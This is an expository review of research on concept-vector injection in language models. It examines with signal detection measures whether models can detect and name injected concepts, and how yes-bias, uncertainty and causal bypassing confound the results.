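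In a second experiment, the models completed a whole list of pairs before being asked about any of them, which removed the ceiling. Without feedback, most models had a d' near 0. Llama 3.3 70B reached 2.0 on the shorter list and 1.6 on the longer one. The shorter list had only five test words of each kind per run, so even a perfect run gets a corrected d' of 2.8. Llama's true sensitivity may therefore be higher than its average.

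Ranjan and colleagues emphasise that the advantage for internal words became an advantage for external ones. Without feedback, the models were right about 76% of the external words and 38% of the internal ones. These averages correspond to a d' of 0.4 and a c of 0.5, a clear bias towards answering "external". In most of its runs, one version of Gemma 3 27B called every internal word external. When the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right, accuracy was 57% for both kinds of word, which gives a d' of 0.3 and a c of 0. On average, feedback removed the bias but did not improve sensitivity.

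Individual models differed widely from the average. On the shorter list, feedback raised Llama 3.3 70B's d' to 2.3 but lowered Gemma 3 12B's to −0.95. Gemma therefore tended to give the wrong source, which a shift in threshold alone cannot explain. The hit rate could vary in this experiment, unlike in the first, so d' and c could show the difference.

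## Asking a model whether a concept was injected into it

The tests described so far all leave clues in the text. A question can look hard, an answer can look wrong, and an essay can look like AI writing, so a model can score well without access to its own state. Concept injection removes those clues. A researcher alters the model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything, using the same prompt as when the activations are unaltered.

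The injection itself may bias the model toward saying yes. Because the injection is present only on trials where yes is correct, that bias would then show up as sensitivity in the usual measures.

### Making and injecting a concept vector

The simplest way to make a concept vector is by subtraction.

1. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, just before the reply begins.
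2. The researcher does the same for many other words and averages the results.
3. Subtracting the average from the activations for "bread" leaves a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, that stands for bread.
4. While the model processes a different prompt, the researcher multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at the same layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

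The later layers then process the altered activations. The model starts to mention bread unprompted when the injection is strong enough, which suggests that the vector carries the concept. It produces garbled text if the injection is too strong.

### Lindsey's test of Claude models

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this method on nine production models from Anthropic, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025). In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. After the model replies "Ok", the researcher asks "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers.

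Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, including dust, poetry and volcanoes, and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Without injection, the production models made no false claims in 100 trials. Some "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusals, often claimed to detect a thought when there was none. Most base models did too, and none of them had more successes than false alarms.

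With ten hits in 50 trials and no false alarms in 100, the log-linear correction gives a d' of 1.8 and a c of 1.7, which would mean good sensitivity with a very strict threshold. But the two rates count different things, because a hit requires naming the right concept, while any claim of detection without an injection is a false alarm. Counting every yes on injection trials as a hit could only raise d'. The mismatch also makes the base models hard to judge. A base model could say yes more often with injection than without and still score below zero because it rarely named the concept.

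Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection. The model answered yes 20% of the time without an injected concept and 42% of the time with one, which gives a d' of about 0.6. Only two of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept.

Lindsey recognised that injection might simply make the model answer yes when it would otherwise answer no. To check, he injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half of the 20 control questions were about facts ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?") and half were about the model ("Are you a human?"). Injection did not increase the number of yes answers.

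### When injection itself pushes towards yes

The formula for d' assumes that a bias toward saying yes raises both hits and false alarms. But in a concept injection test, the researcher counts hits on trials with injection and false alarms on trials without it. If injection makes the model more likely to say yes to any question, it raises hits but not false alarms.

Suppose a pill's only effect is to make people agreeable. A researcher secretly gives it to half of a group, then asks everyone whether they have taken a pill. The people who took it say yes more often, so the group's answers have a positive d', even though nobody has noticed anything.

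The effect can be large enough to reproduce Lindsey's numbers even in a model that cannot detect injections at all. Suppose that without injection, the model's threshold for saying yes is 2.6 standard deviations above its average evidence for yes, so it says yes on 0.5% of trials. If injection adds 1.8 standard deviations to its preference for yes, whatever the question, it says yes on about 20% of trials. Its d' is then 1.8 and its AUROC is 0.90.

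Running more trials or allowing for unequal curves would not help, because the d' of 1.8 correctly measures how well the answers separate injected from uninjected trials, whatever the cause.

Requiring the model to name the concept helps less than it might seem. A general push towards yes cannot determine which concept the model names, but the vector is still active during the answer and makes words about the concept more likely. Once the model has written that it detects a thought about something, the vector may be enough to produce the concept's name. Lindsey accepts that naming the concept is unsurprising once the model has noticed an injection, and thinks the noticing is what needs explaining.

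Researchers can deal with the problem by asking a question that a push towards yes cannot answer, such as which of several sentences received the injection (the subject of the next section). Or they can keep the yes-or-no question and measure the push separately, by asking control questions under the same injection:

net effect = shift on the detection question − shift on the control question

Each shift is the result with injection minus the result without it. Lindsey's control makes the same comparison but counts yes-answers, and the choice of what to count matters a great deal.

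### Equal shifts in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the push in Llama 3.1 8B using logits, the scores a model turns into word probabilities. The logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO" shows how strongly the model leans towards yes, even when it would answer no.

The prompt contained a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and the researchers injected a concept only while the model processed that sentence. They then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in the sentence. They tried eight layers and five strengths, with ten concepts and ten sentences for each combination. Without injection, the difference between the logits was −3.96, a clear preference for no.

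Injection at the first layer and at the greatest strength gave an "adjusted accuracy" of 97.3%, where chance is 50%. This measure counts an injected trial as correct if the logit difference between yes and no rose above its value without injection, even if the model still answered no. The difference rose by 3.19 on average, to −0.77, which still favors no.

Hahami and colleagues then made the same injections and asked factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injection shifted Llama's logit difference toward yes by 3.22, slightly more than on the detection question. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the net effect (the detection shift minus the factual one) averaged −0.01 logits.

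Injections at layer 8 or later shifted the answers to both questions slightly towards no, by up to 0.4 logits on average, so "yes-bias" is an imprecise name for the effect. The important finding is that the answers to both questions shifted together, whether towards yes or no.

The result shows only that the yes-or-no question was useless for finding out whether Llama 3.1 8B is sensitive to injections. The same model did far better than chance when Hahami and colleagues asked it which sentence had received an injection, or which of two injections was stronger.

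### Why counting yes-answers can miss the push

If yes and no are the only possible answers, the probability of yes depends on the logit difference, L:

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. The table shows the effect of a 3.2-logit shift from different starting points.

| Logit difference before | P(yes) before | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 77% |
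| −3.96 | 1.9% | 32% |
| −7 | 0.09% | 2.2% |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

The second row is Llama's starting point on the detection question. Under injection, a model that starts there would say yes to about a third of the detection questions. If it starts at −10 on the control questions, it would say yes to about one in 900 of them. A researcher who counts yes answers would conclude that the injection affects only the detection question, although it shifted the answers to both kinds of question equally.

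Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, found this pattern in Mistral Small (22 billion parameters). He asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, as a control, whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. As he strengthened the injection, the model's preference for yes rose in much the same way on both questions. At a middle strength it answered yes to the first and no to the second, so it would have passed a test that counted answers. A reader who repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 models found that the two curves rose together for some concepts, but that for others the detection curve rose well before the control.

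This affects how to read Lindsey's control. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) write in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that the confound was not present in the large Claude models. That conclusion rests on a count of yes-answers to questions with obvious answers, where even a strong push toward yes would barely show. The count rules out a push strong enough to make Opus 4.1 say it is human. Checking for a weaker push, one that could still change the answer to a less settled question, would require the logits, which outside researchers cannot access.

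Control questions are more informative when the model is unsure of the answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sorted their control questions by how unsure the model was. They switched the injection off before asking the question. The table covers the prompts that described the injection correctly.

| Question asked | Largest change in P(yes) |
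|---|---|
| Obvious answer, yes or no | under 0.2 points |
| Matter of opinion ("Does pineapple belong on pizza?") | 8.0 points |
| Common misconception ("Do snakes have eyelids?") | 25.8 points |
| Whether a concept was injected | 39.1 points |

The changes in the first row are weak evidence, for the reason just given. The second row is better evidence. With a prompt that also explained how a model could detect an earlier injection, the probability of yes on the detection question rose from 0.8% without injection to 39.9% with it, a shift of about 4.4 logits. The same shift would take an opinion question from 50% to 99%. An equal shift toward yes on every question therefore cannot explain the result, provided that each opinion question starts near 50%, not just their average.

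The result in the third row is less favorable. With several of the prompts, injection shifted the model's answers to the questions about misconceptions more than its answer to the question about injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that injection may interact with the model's uncertainty.

### A pull towards uncertainty

*Introspection or entropy?*, a 2026 blog post, develops that idea. It repeats the test on 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths, and computes the net effect in logits. The control questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", have obvious answers.

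The net effect averaged +0.013 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.16, but the effects in individual models were far from zero. The effect was +4.14 for Qwen 1.7B, +3.27 for Llama 3B, −2.79 for OLMo 7B and −2.83 for Qwen 32B. Those four values alone imply that an interval for the average across models should extend at least one logit either way, so the published interval must treat something other than the model as the unit of analysis. The average does not describe any of the 14 models well. The data show that a positive net effect is not typical and that the effect does not simply grow with model size.

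The post explains the shifts as injection pulling the model towards uncertainty. When the model strongly prefers "no" to begin with, injection shifts it towards "yes", and the shift is larger when the preference is stronger. A push towards "yes" would have the same effect on these questions, so the author inverted them. The factual controls became questions like "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A push towards "yes" should strengthen the model's "yes" to the question about the Earth, while a pull towards uncertainty should weaken it.

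The results differed between models. In Qwen 8B, Qwen 235B and Gemma 27B, the preference for answering yes to obvious facts weakened, as the pull predicts. In Gemma 1B and Mistral 123B, it strengthened. Qwen 14B leaned further towards calling the trial a control when there had been an injection. The pattern was much clearer when the author pooled the questions from all the models and plotted them by their starting preference. There, large preferences in either direction shrank towards zero. The author acknowledges that the inversion test is noisy and that the mechanism is unknown.

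If the pull is real, reversing the question no longer exposes the bias. A model's default answer is "no" to the original question and "yes" to the reversed one, both meaning that nothing has been injected. Weakening that default moves both answers in the correct direction, just as real detection would.

Second, subtracting the shift on a control question can remove too much. Suppose injection shrinks every logit difference by 30%. A detection question that starts at −4 moves up by 1.2, and a factual question that starts at −16 moves up by 4.8. The net effect is −3.6, which would cancel a real detection effect of the same size. If the starting points were swapped, the net effect would be +3.6 without any detection. The controls need to start at about the same point as the detection question, or the analysis needs to adjust for the difference.

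The post also includes a mismatch test. The author asked a model whether it detected a thought about a concept, such as oceans, while injecting the vector for either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. If the model can identify the injected concept, it should lean further towards yes when the two match. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference, which supports the claim that their yes-answers don't depend on the content of the injection. The author infers more broadly that the models fail to represent their internal state, but a model that detected a disturbance without identifying its content would get the same result.

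In a comment on the post, one of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* objected that the injection stays on while the model answers. The commenter argues that this adds noise to the logits the post measures and makes it impossible to tell whether the model names a concept because it recognised it or because the vector makes the word more likely. The second point is right, and it applies equally to Lindsey's main test. But the noise cannot fully explain the shifts on control questions, because Hahami and colleagues found matching shifts when they injected concepts only into an earlier sentence.

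### Detecting a disturbance without its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran Lindsey's test on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts at several layers and strengths, in more than 87,000 trials. When garbled and irrelevant replies were excluded, Qwen claimed to detect a thought on between 4% and 54% of these trials, depending on the layer, and Llama on between 4% and 32%. Neither model claimed to detect a thought when nothing was injected, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so a false-alarm rate of several per cent would be compatible with the data.

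The models were much worse at naming the concept. At the best layers, Qwen named it on 14% of trials and Llama on 13%. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses were typically common, concrete, pleasant things unrelated to the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald switched the injection off just before the answer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection about as often as when it was left on, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been at a middle or late layer. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

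The guesses alone don't show that the model detected an injection, so the case for detection depends on the controls. A model that says yes because of a general push toward yes would also have to make up a concept, and might well say "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald first repeated Lindsey's check with 20 unrelated questions, using 15,000 injected trials per model, and found little general bias toward yes. Of the questions Qwen answered no to before injection, only "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" rose above 3% yes, reaching 23%. For Llama, the only exception was whether snakes have eyelids, at 11%. They also checked the models' internal probabilities of yes and no, which answers the objection to relying on counts of yes answers. At most layers, injection left the ratio of yes to no at or below its normal level on these questions, whereas on the detection question it raised the ratio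 greatly, even when the model went on to answer no.

The results were different for questions that the models answered yes to without injection. Without injection, Qwen said that it could remember previous conversations and that a household fire could destroy a diamond. With injection, it said yes to these questions only 54% and 52% of the time. Llama's rate of yes answers to the diamond question fell to 30%. The researchers asked each question only once without injection, so the baselines are rough, but these drops look more like increased uncertainty than a bias towards yes.

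The next set of controls copied the form of the main test: the model was told that the researcher would do something on half of the trials, and was then asked whether it had happened. At Qwen's layer 30 with the highest strength, injection led the model to claim on 29% of trials that it had hands it could feel, and to agree on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

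These figures show how much the estimate of sensitivity depends on where the false alarms come from. The table combines Qwen's detection rate at layer 30, which averaged 54% over all strengths, with four possible false-alarm rates.

| Source of false alarms | F | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Detection question, no injection | 0 of 30 | 2.2 |
| Breathing underwater, with injection | 0.4% | 2.8 |
| Trump and the cow, with injection | 16% | 1.1 |
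| Feeling one's hands, with injection | 29% | 0.65 |

The comparison is rough because the rates do not all cover the same layers and strengths, and the four questions may have different baselines. It still indicates that more than half of Qwen's apparent sensitivity at this layer could come from a tendency to confirm odd claims in this format. The rest is evidence for detection, because Qwen confirmed the true claim more often than the false ones.

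When Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept at many other layers, the model said that another model had received an injected thought as often as it said so about itself, and at some strengths more often. It had no evidence about the other model, having been shown only a transcript in which a researcher asks that model about an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald interpret this as a yes-bias specific to the prompt. It might also be a real signal that the model attributes to the wrong party, since a system could detect a disturbance without detecting whose it is. Either way, a yes at those layers is not a reliable report about the model's own state.

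In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that at some layers the model said yes mainly when asked about itself, and they took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that the prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they lengthened the prompt about the model itself to match, its yes-answers fell to a similar level. When they used a short prompt about another model, yes-answers rose sharply, though often not as high as for the model itself. Prompt length therefore accounted for much of the original difference.

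*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* tested the same Llama model and reports no successes in 400 injected trials and no false alarms in 80 trials without injection. Its author suspects that the ability depends on Anthropic's post-training. The choice of layers may also explain part of the conflict. The null result covers layers 70 to 100, while Lederman and Mahowald obtained their highest rate at layer 30 and their lowest at layer 70. At layer 80, their Llama named the right concept on only 0.7% of trials. If a success required the right name, that rate would give about three successes in 400 trials, so the two results differ little at that layer.

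### Random vectors as the comparison

A researcher can also change the no-cases instead of the question, by injecting a random vector that represents no concept, so that both kinds of trial disturb the model's activations. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) makes this comparison in models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection on 61% of trials with a concept vector, 9% of trials with a random vector, and none of the trials without an injection. With random injections as the no-cases, d' is 1.6.

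In that study, concept injections did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated false questions, although this result was again based on counting answers. The model named the concept on only 3.3% of the detection trials, compared with 8.7% when it received the same injection without being asked about its thoughts. This fits the idea that a model can detect an injection without identifying its content.

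A random vector is an imperfect control for a concept vector, even at the same length. Later layers respond to directions that carry meaning and may largely ignore others, so a concept vector can disturb the model's processing more. In Lindsey's study, random vectors needed a greater strength to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 met the criteria on only nine of 100 trials. The comparison rules out that any disturbance of a given size makes the model answer yes. It leaves open whether vectors that affect later layers more also bias the model more strongly toward yes.

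### The default answer of no

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the cause of the yes-answers inside Gemma 3 27B. The base model, before post-training, claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials without injection and on 40% to 42% of trials with it, so its d' was about 0. If injection had biased the model towards yes by a constant amount, it would have said yes more often on the injection trials. Making the model less certain would instead move its rate of yes-answers towards 50%, which would have little effect on a rate already at 42%.

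The post-trained model made no false claims and detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. After Macar and colleagues removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They describe this as evidence that the model has more introspective capacity than it normally shows. The new rates give a d' of 1.8 and a c of 0.55. The original false-alarm rate could have been 0.1%, since a rate that low could easily produce no false alarms in a modest number of trials. If so, d' was also 1.8 before the change, and c was about 2.2. Removing refusals may therefore have lowered the threshold for reporting an injection without changing sensitivity.

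They also tested whether detection is explained by a single direction that makes the model say yes. If it is, reversing a vector that pushes the model towards yes should push it towards no. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23% of pairs, the model claimed detection both times. Lindsey had likewise found that reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals. This is good evidence against a single yes direction, but a large disturbance in any direction could still push the model towards uncertainty.

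Macar and colleagues describe a two-stage mechanism. Some features (patterns of activation that researchers can isolate), which they call gates, are active by default and promote the answer "No". An injected concept activates many other features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Restoring the strongest gates to their normal activity cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

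This circuit responds to a disturbance and controls the answer, as a detector would. But many of the gates are also active on ordinary text in which someone answers no to a question. If they support "no" to questions in general, suppressing them would weaken that answer whatever the model is asked, and the circuit would cause the bias. To distinguish a detector from a weakened default of "no", researchers could suppress the gates without any injection and measure the logits on unrelated questions whose logits start at the same point as the detection question's.

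## Asking which sentence or which concept was injected

Injecting a concept can make a model more likely to answer yes to almost any question, so its yes answers on a yes-or-no test may look like detection. Several researchers have therefore told the model that there was an injection and asked where it was, how strong it was, or what it was about.

Adding the same amount to the score of every possible answer leaves their probabilities unchanged, so an effect that is the same wherever the injection occurs cannot help the model locate the injection. A preference for certain numbers or words can still affect the answers, so the design has to account for it separately.

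### Which sentence received the injection

Godet proposed this kind of test in a blog post, *Introspection via localization* (2025). He showed a model five short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and injected a concept only while the model processed one of them. He also wrote the start of the model's reply, which said that the model had detected an injected thought and ended with the word "SENTENCE". The model only had to supply the number, so its threshold for saying yes did not affect the result.

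Gemma 3 27B gave the right number in 49 of 50 trials (98%, against 20% by chance) when the injection was at layer 18 of 62. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because the sample is small and this was the best of the layers tried. Godet suggests that models do worse on the yes-or-no question because their threshold for reporting an injection is too high, not because they lack the sensitivity to detect one.

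In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, whose yes-or-no answers had shown no sensitivity. They gave it the same ten sentences in the same order each time and moved the injection through all ten positions. A model unaffected by the injection gives the same number every time and is right for exactly one position, so it scores 10% whichever number it favors.

Llama reached 88% with injections at layer 2, 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4, each at a favourable strength. Under the equal-width model, 88% in a ten-way choice corresponds to a d' of about 2.9. From layer 11 onwards, accuracy was at or below chance.

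These are results for the best settings. A later paper by the same group, discussed below, averages the model's accuracy over layers throughout the network and over four injection strengths, and gets only 16.8%.

### Which injection was stronger

Hahami and colleagues also injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. To remove any preference for "1" or "2", they subtracted the difference between the two scores measured without injection. The model therefore got credit if the swap moved its scores in the right direction, even if its answer stayed the same.

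At layer 3, Llama was right 83% of the time for strengths of 7 and 3, and 73% of the time for strengths of 6 and 2, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy averaged 47% across layers 15 to 30. The 83% corresponds to a d' of about 1.3, much lower than the d' of 2.9 for finding the altered sentence, although the two accuracy percentages are similar.

Hahami and colleagues infer that the model has a graded sense of strength, because it did better with strengths of 7 and 3 than with 5 and 3. But the size of the gap is not all that matters, since 7 and 3 are as far apart as 6 and 2.

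### Finding an odd sentence

High accuracy on these tasks shows that injecting into a sentence makes the model more likely to pick that sentence. *Introspection via localization* further concludes that high accuracy must imply introspective ability. But if the injection simply makes the sentence look odd, a model can find it without representing anything about its own state.

Attention heads, the standard language model components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, could help a model identify the injected sentence because they weight earlier words by content. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured which sentence gained the most attention from the end of the prompt. For all 32 heads at layer 3, the altered sentence always gained the most.

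The answer took longer to form. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to convert the activations at successive layers into word probabilities. The correct number ranked first 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, while the disturbance faded. This gradual build-up would explain why late injections fail, since few layers remain to turn the disturbance into an answer. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model uses the general machinery that processes ordinary text, with no special circuit for introspection.

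Readers of Godet's post tested what the models were responding to. One asked Qwen 2.5 14B different questions. The model picked the injected sentence 89% of the time when asked where the thought was, 90% when asked which sentence was most abstract, and 1% when asked which was most concrete. The vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may simply have made the sentence seem more abstract. The 1% result also shows that whether the model picks the injected sentence depends on the question.

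Another reader left the activations alone and changed the text of one sentence. When that sentence had typos, Qwen and Gemma 3 27B both picked it every time as the one with the injected thought. When it was in French, they picked it 87% of the time. When one sentence had typos and another had an injection, Qwen picked the sentence with typos 94% of the time and the injected one 6%. Warning that one sentence might be a decoy barely changed this.

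Both models can therefore find an anomaly, but these results give little reason to think that they can tell a change in their processing from a change in the text. Hahami and colleagues' design rules out clues in the text, because the sentences stay the same, but the model could still be treating an injected sentence as a strange piece of text.

### Training a model to find the sentence

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had been altered. They varied the concept, the strength and usually the layer of the injection across training examples. The table gives accuracy on concepts held out from training, averaged over all the layers and strengths they tested.

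| Model | Which sentence (chance 10%) | Which was stronger (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |

The improvement on the trained task is large, and a bias towards answering yes can't explain it. The two larger models had already reached 100% at their best settings before training, so training only widened the range of settings at which they succeeded. The smallest model probably gained most because the test covered all depths, while training used injections no deeper than layer 15, which covers the whole of the 1B model but only half of the 8B model.

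Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to comparing strengths, which the models had not practised. The largest gain on that task came from a version of the 1B model that they had also trained to name the concept. Its score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is barely above chance. The starting score is odd, because a model that ignored the injections would score exactly 50% after the swap. Either the untrained model tended to choose the weaker injection, or the scoring counted some trials as wrong for another reason. The better evidence of transfer is that the trained 1B model reached 100% at some settings, while the untrained one never exceeded 49.9%.

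Hahami and colleagues interpret the yes-or-no test that motivated their work in two contradictory ways. Injection shifted answers to the detection question and to factual questions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.999. In the main text, they conclude that the shift is entirely a bias towards answering yes, but in an appendix they cite the same correlation as confirming "genuine sensitivity" to the injection. They treat the near-zero average (−0.006 logits) as the shift on the factual questions in the appendix, but as the difference between the two shifts in the main text. The main text must be right, because their earlier paper reports shifts of up to 3.22 logits on factual questions.

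### An injection that ends before the question

In the localisation tests, the injection is still affecting part of the prompt when the model answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening message and a reply they had written in advance. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in that reply. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the only trace was in the stored results of the model's earlier processing, which the model can use through attention when it processes later words.

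With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of yes was 0.2% without injection (the false-alarm rate) and 0.3% with it. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and quoted a summary of Lindsey's results. The probability of yes with injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose only to 0.8%.

| Prompt | H | F | d' | c |
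|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| With the document | 0.399 | 0.008 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The document made the model more likely to say yes with or without an injection, but most of the change came from injection having a much larger effect on the answer. If the document had changed only the model's threshold for saying yes, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would have come with a hit rate of 1% to 2%.

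A larger effect doesn't necessarily mean better detection, because the document might have made the answer easier to disturb. The results on the control questions described earlier are evidence against a uniform shift, although the answers about common misconceptions also changed a good deal. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

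Llama 3.3 70B's results are harder to reconcile with a model reading its own state. It got worse with the same document. Its false-alarm rate rose to 97%, and its balanced accuracy of 37.9% implies a hit rate of about 73%, so the injection made it answer yes less often. Detecting the injection should not reduce yes answers, but the pull towards uncertainty described earlier would, because it weakens whatever answer the model prefers.

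Qwen2.5-72B did best, with a balanced accuracy of 96.6%, on a prompt that wrongly said the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights. The model reliably agreed that something had happened to it, but the description it agreed to was wrong. Qwen-32B did best when asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, with meaningless filler text added to the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a model could answer this question because of the concept itself, without noticing any intervention.

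### Naming the concept and causal bypassing

Asking what an injected thought is about also removes the bias towards answering yes, but an intervention can cause an accurate report by a route that does not pass through the state the report describes. Morris and Plunkett called this problem causal bypassing in a 2025 blog post, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises.

For example, a model injected with a vector for bread may name bread only because the vector makes that word more likely. The answer is accurate and caused by the injection, but the model may not have detected an injected thought. Similarly, a person shown the word "bread" too briefly to notice it may be more likely to name bread when asked to think of a food.

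An injected concept can affect a model's reply even when the model denies noticing an injected thought. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B never reported an injected thought when given a vector for mirrors, but one of its denials mentioned the limits of self-perception.

Macar and colleagues measured naming separately, in a test they call forced identification. They started the model's reply with the claim that it had detected a thought and let the model complete it with what the thought was about. Detection was most frequent for injections in the middle layers, whereas forced identification improved towards the late layers, where a vector influences the next word more directly. Restoring the "gate" features cut detection by about three quarters but reduced forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model can therefore name a concept by a route that largely avoids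 the detection circuit, so correct naming is weak evidence that it detected anything.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a stricter naming test. After removing the injection, they showed Qwen-32B a numbered list of nine concepts and "no injection", in shuffled order, and asked for a number. A vector that makes the word "love" more likely doesn't do the same for the digit next to it. They measured success in bits of information about which of the nine concepts they had injected, where 3.17 bits would be perfect. The document on introspection raised the result from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66. These figures come from the logit lens at layer 62 of 64, because the signal weakened in the last layers, so they describe information inside the model more than the answers it would give.

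The model also strongly favoured some names. The table shows six of the nine concepts, using the accurate description of the experiment and the document. The middle column is calculated from the published average for each name, and d' and c are calculated by treating the model's probabilities as rates.

| Concept | Named when injected | Named when another was injected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
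| Programming | 99.7% | 36% | 3.1 | −1.2 |
| Truth | 96% | 24% | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Love | 39% | 0.6% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Fear | 10% | 0.5% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Death | 6% | 11% | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0 | 2.9 |

The model recognises "truth" and "love" about equally well as measured by d', but it names "truth" far more readily, so hits alone make it seem much better at recognising "truth". Asking which concept was injected removes the bias towards answering yes, but not the bias towards naming particular concepts, which can be detected only from false alarms.

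The shuffled list blocks the simplest bypass but not every one. Traces of "love" in the stored results could make the word "love" stand out in the list, and the model could then give that word's number without representing that anyone had injected the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the model's later processing carries information about which concept they injected, not that the model monitors its own states. They also note that the model named concepts most accurately with a prompt under which it detected injections at chance.

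### Cautious prompts

Morris and Plunkett regard detection as the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, because a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected. But a model might still say yes as a way to start talking about bread. Macar and colleagues tested this possibility on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B by changing the prompt.

One prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it had not detected an injection. Another offered a reward for detection but a penalty for mentioning any concept. A third told the model to be conservative and said that only 20% of trials had an injection, when 50% did. Under these prompts, both models still detected a moderate share of injections and made no false claims. Their answers are therefore poorly explained as an excuse to mention the concept.

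The prompts do not rule out a shift caused by the injection itself, since that shift would occur only on injected trials whatever the instructions. The absence of false claims also depends on the trial number given in the prompt. Macar and colleagues used numbers from 1 to 10, but some higher numbers caused systematic false alarms. "Trial 30", for example, reliably led the model to report a thought about apples when none had been injected.

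### Training that changes the default answer

Macar and colleagues traced the ability through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, it claimed to detect an injection 11.5 percentage points *less* often when there was one than when there wasn't. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it claimed to detect an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. Between the two stages, its false-alarm rate fell from a high level to almost zero.

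They conclude that DPO makes detection possible. Alternatively, DPO could have changed the model's default answer from yes to no, while injection weakened whichever answer was the default, as it seems to in Llama 3.3 70B. For this to be true, the model before DPO must have said yes on more than half of the trials without injection. Comparing the scores for yes and no before and after DPO, with control questions that start from the same point, would help to decide between the two explanations.

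### A trained vector: more sensitivity or a lower threshold?

Macar and colleagues got the largest improvement by training a single vector and adding it to Gemma's activations on every trial, with or without an injected concept. They trained it on 400 concepts to make the model report an injection when there was one and deny it when there wasn't. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and forced identification by 21.9, with no false alarms.

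They say the vector lowers the threshold for accurate self-report in a model that already has the capacity. Their analysis partly supports this, because the vector contains a general direction towards "yes". But if only the threshold had moved, false alarms should have increased too.

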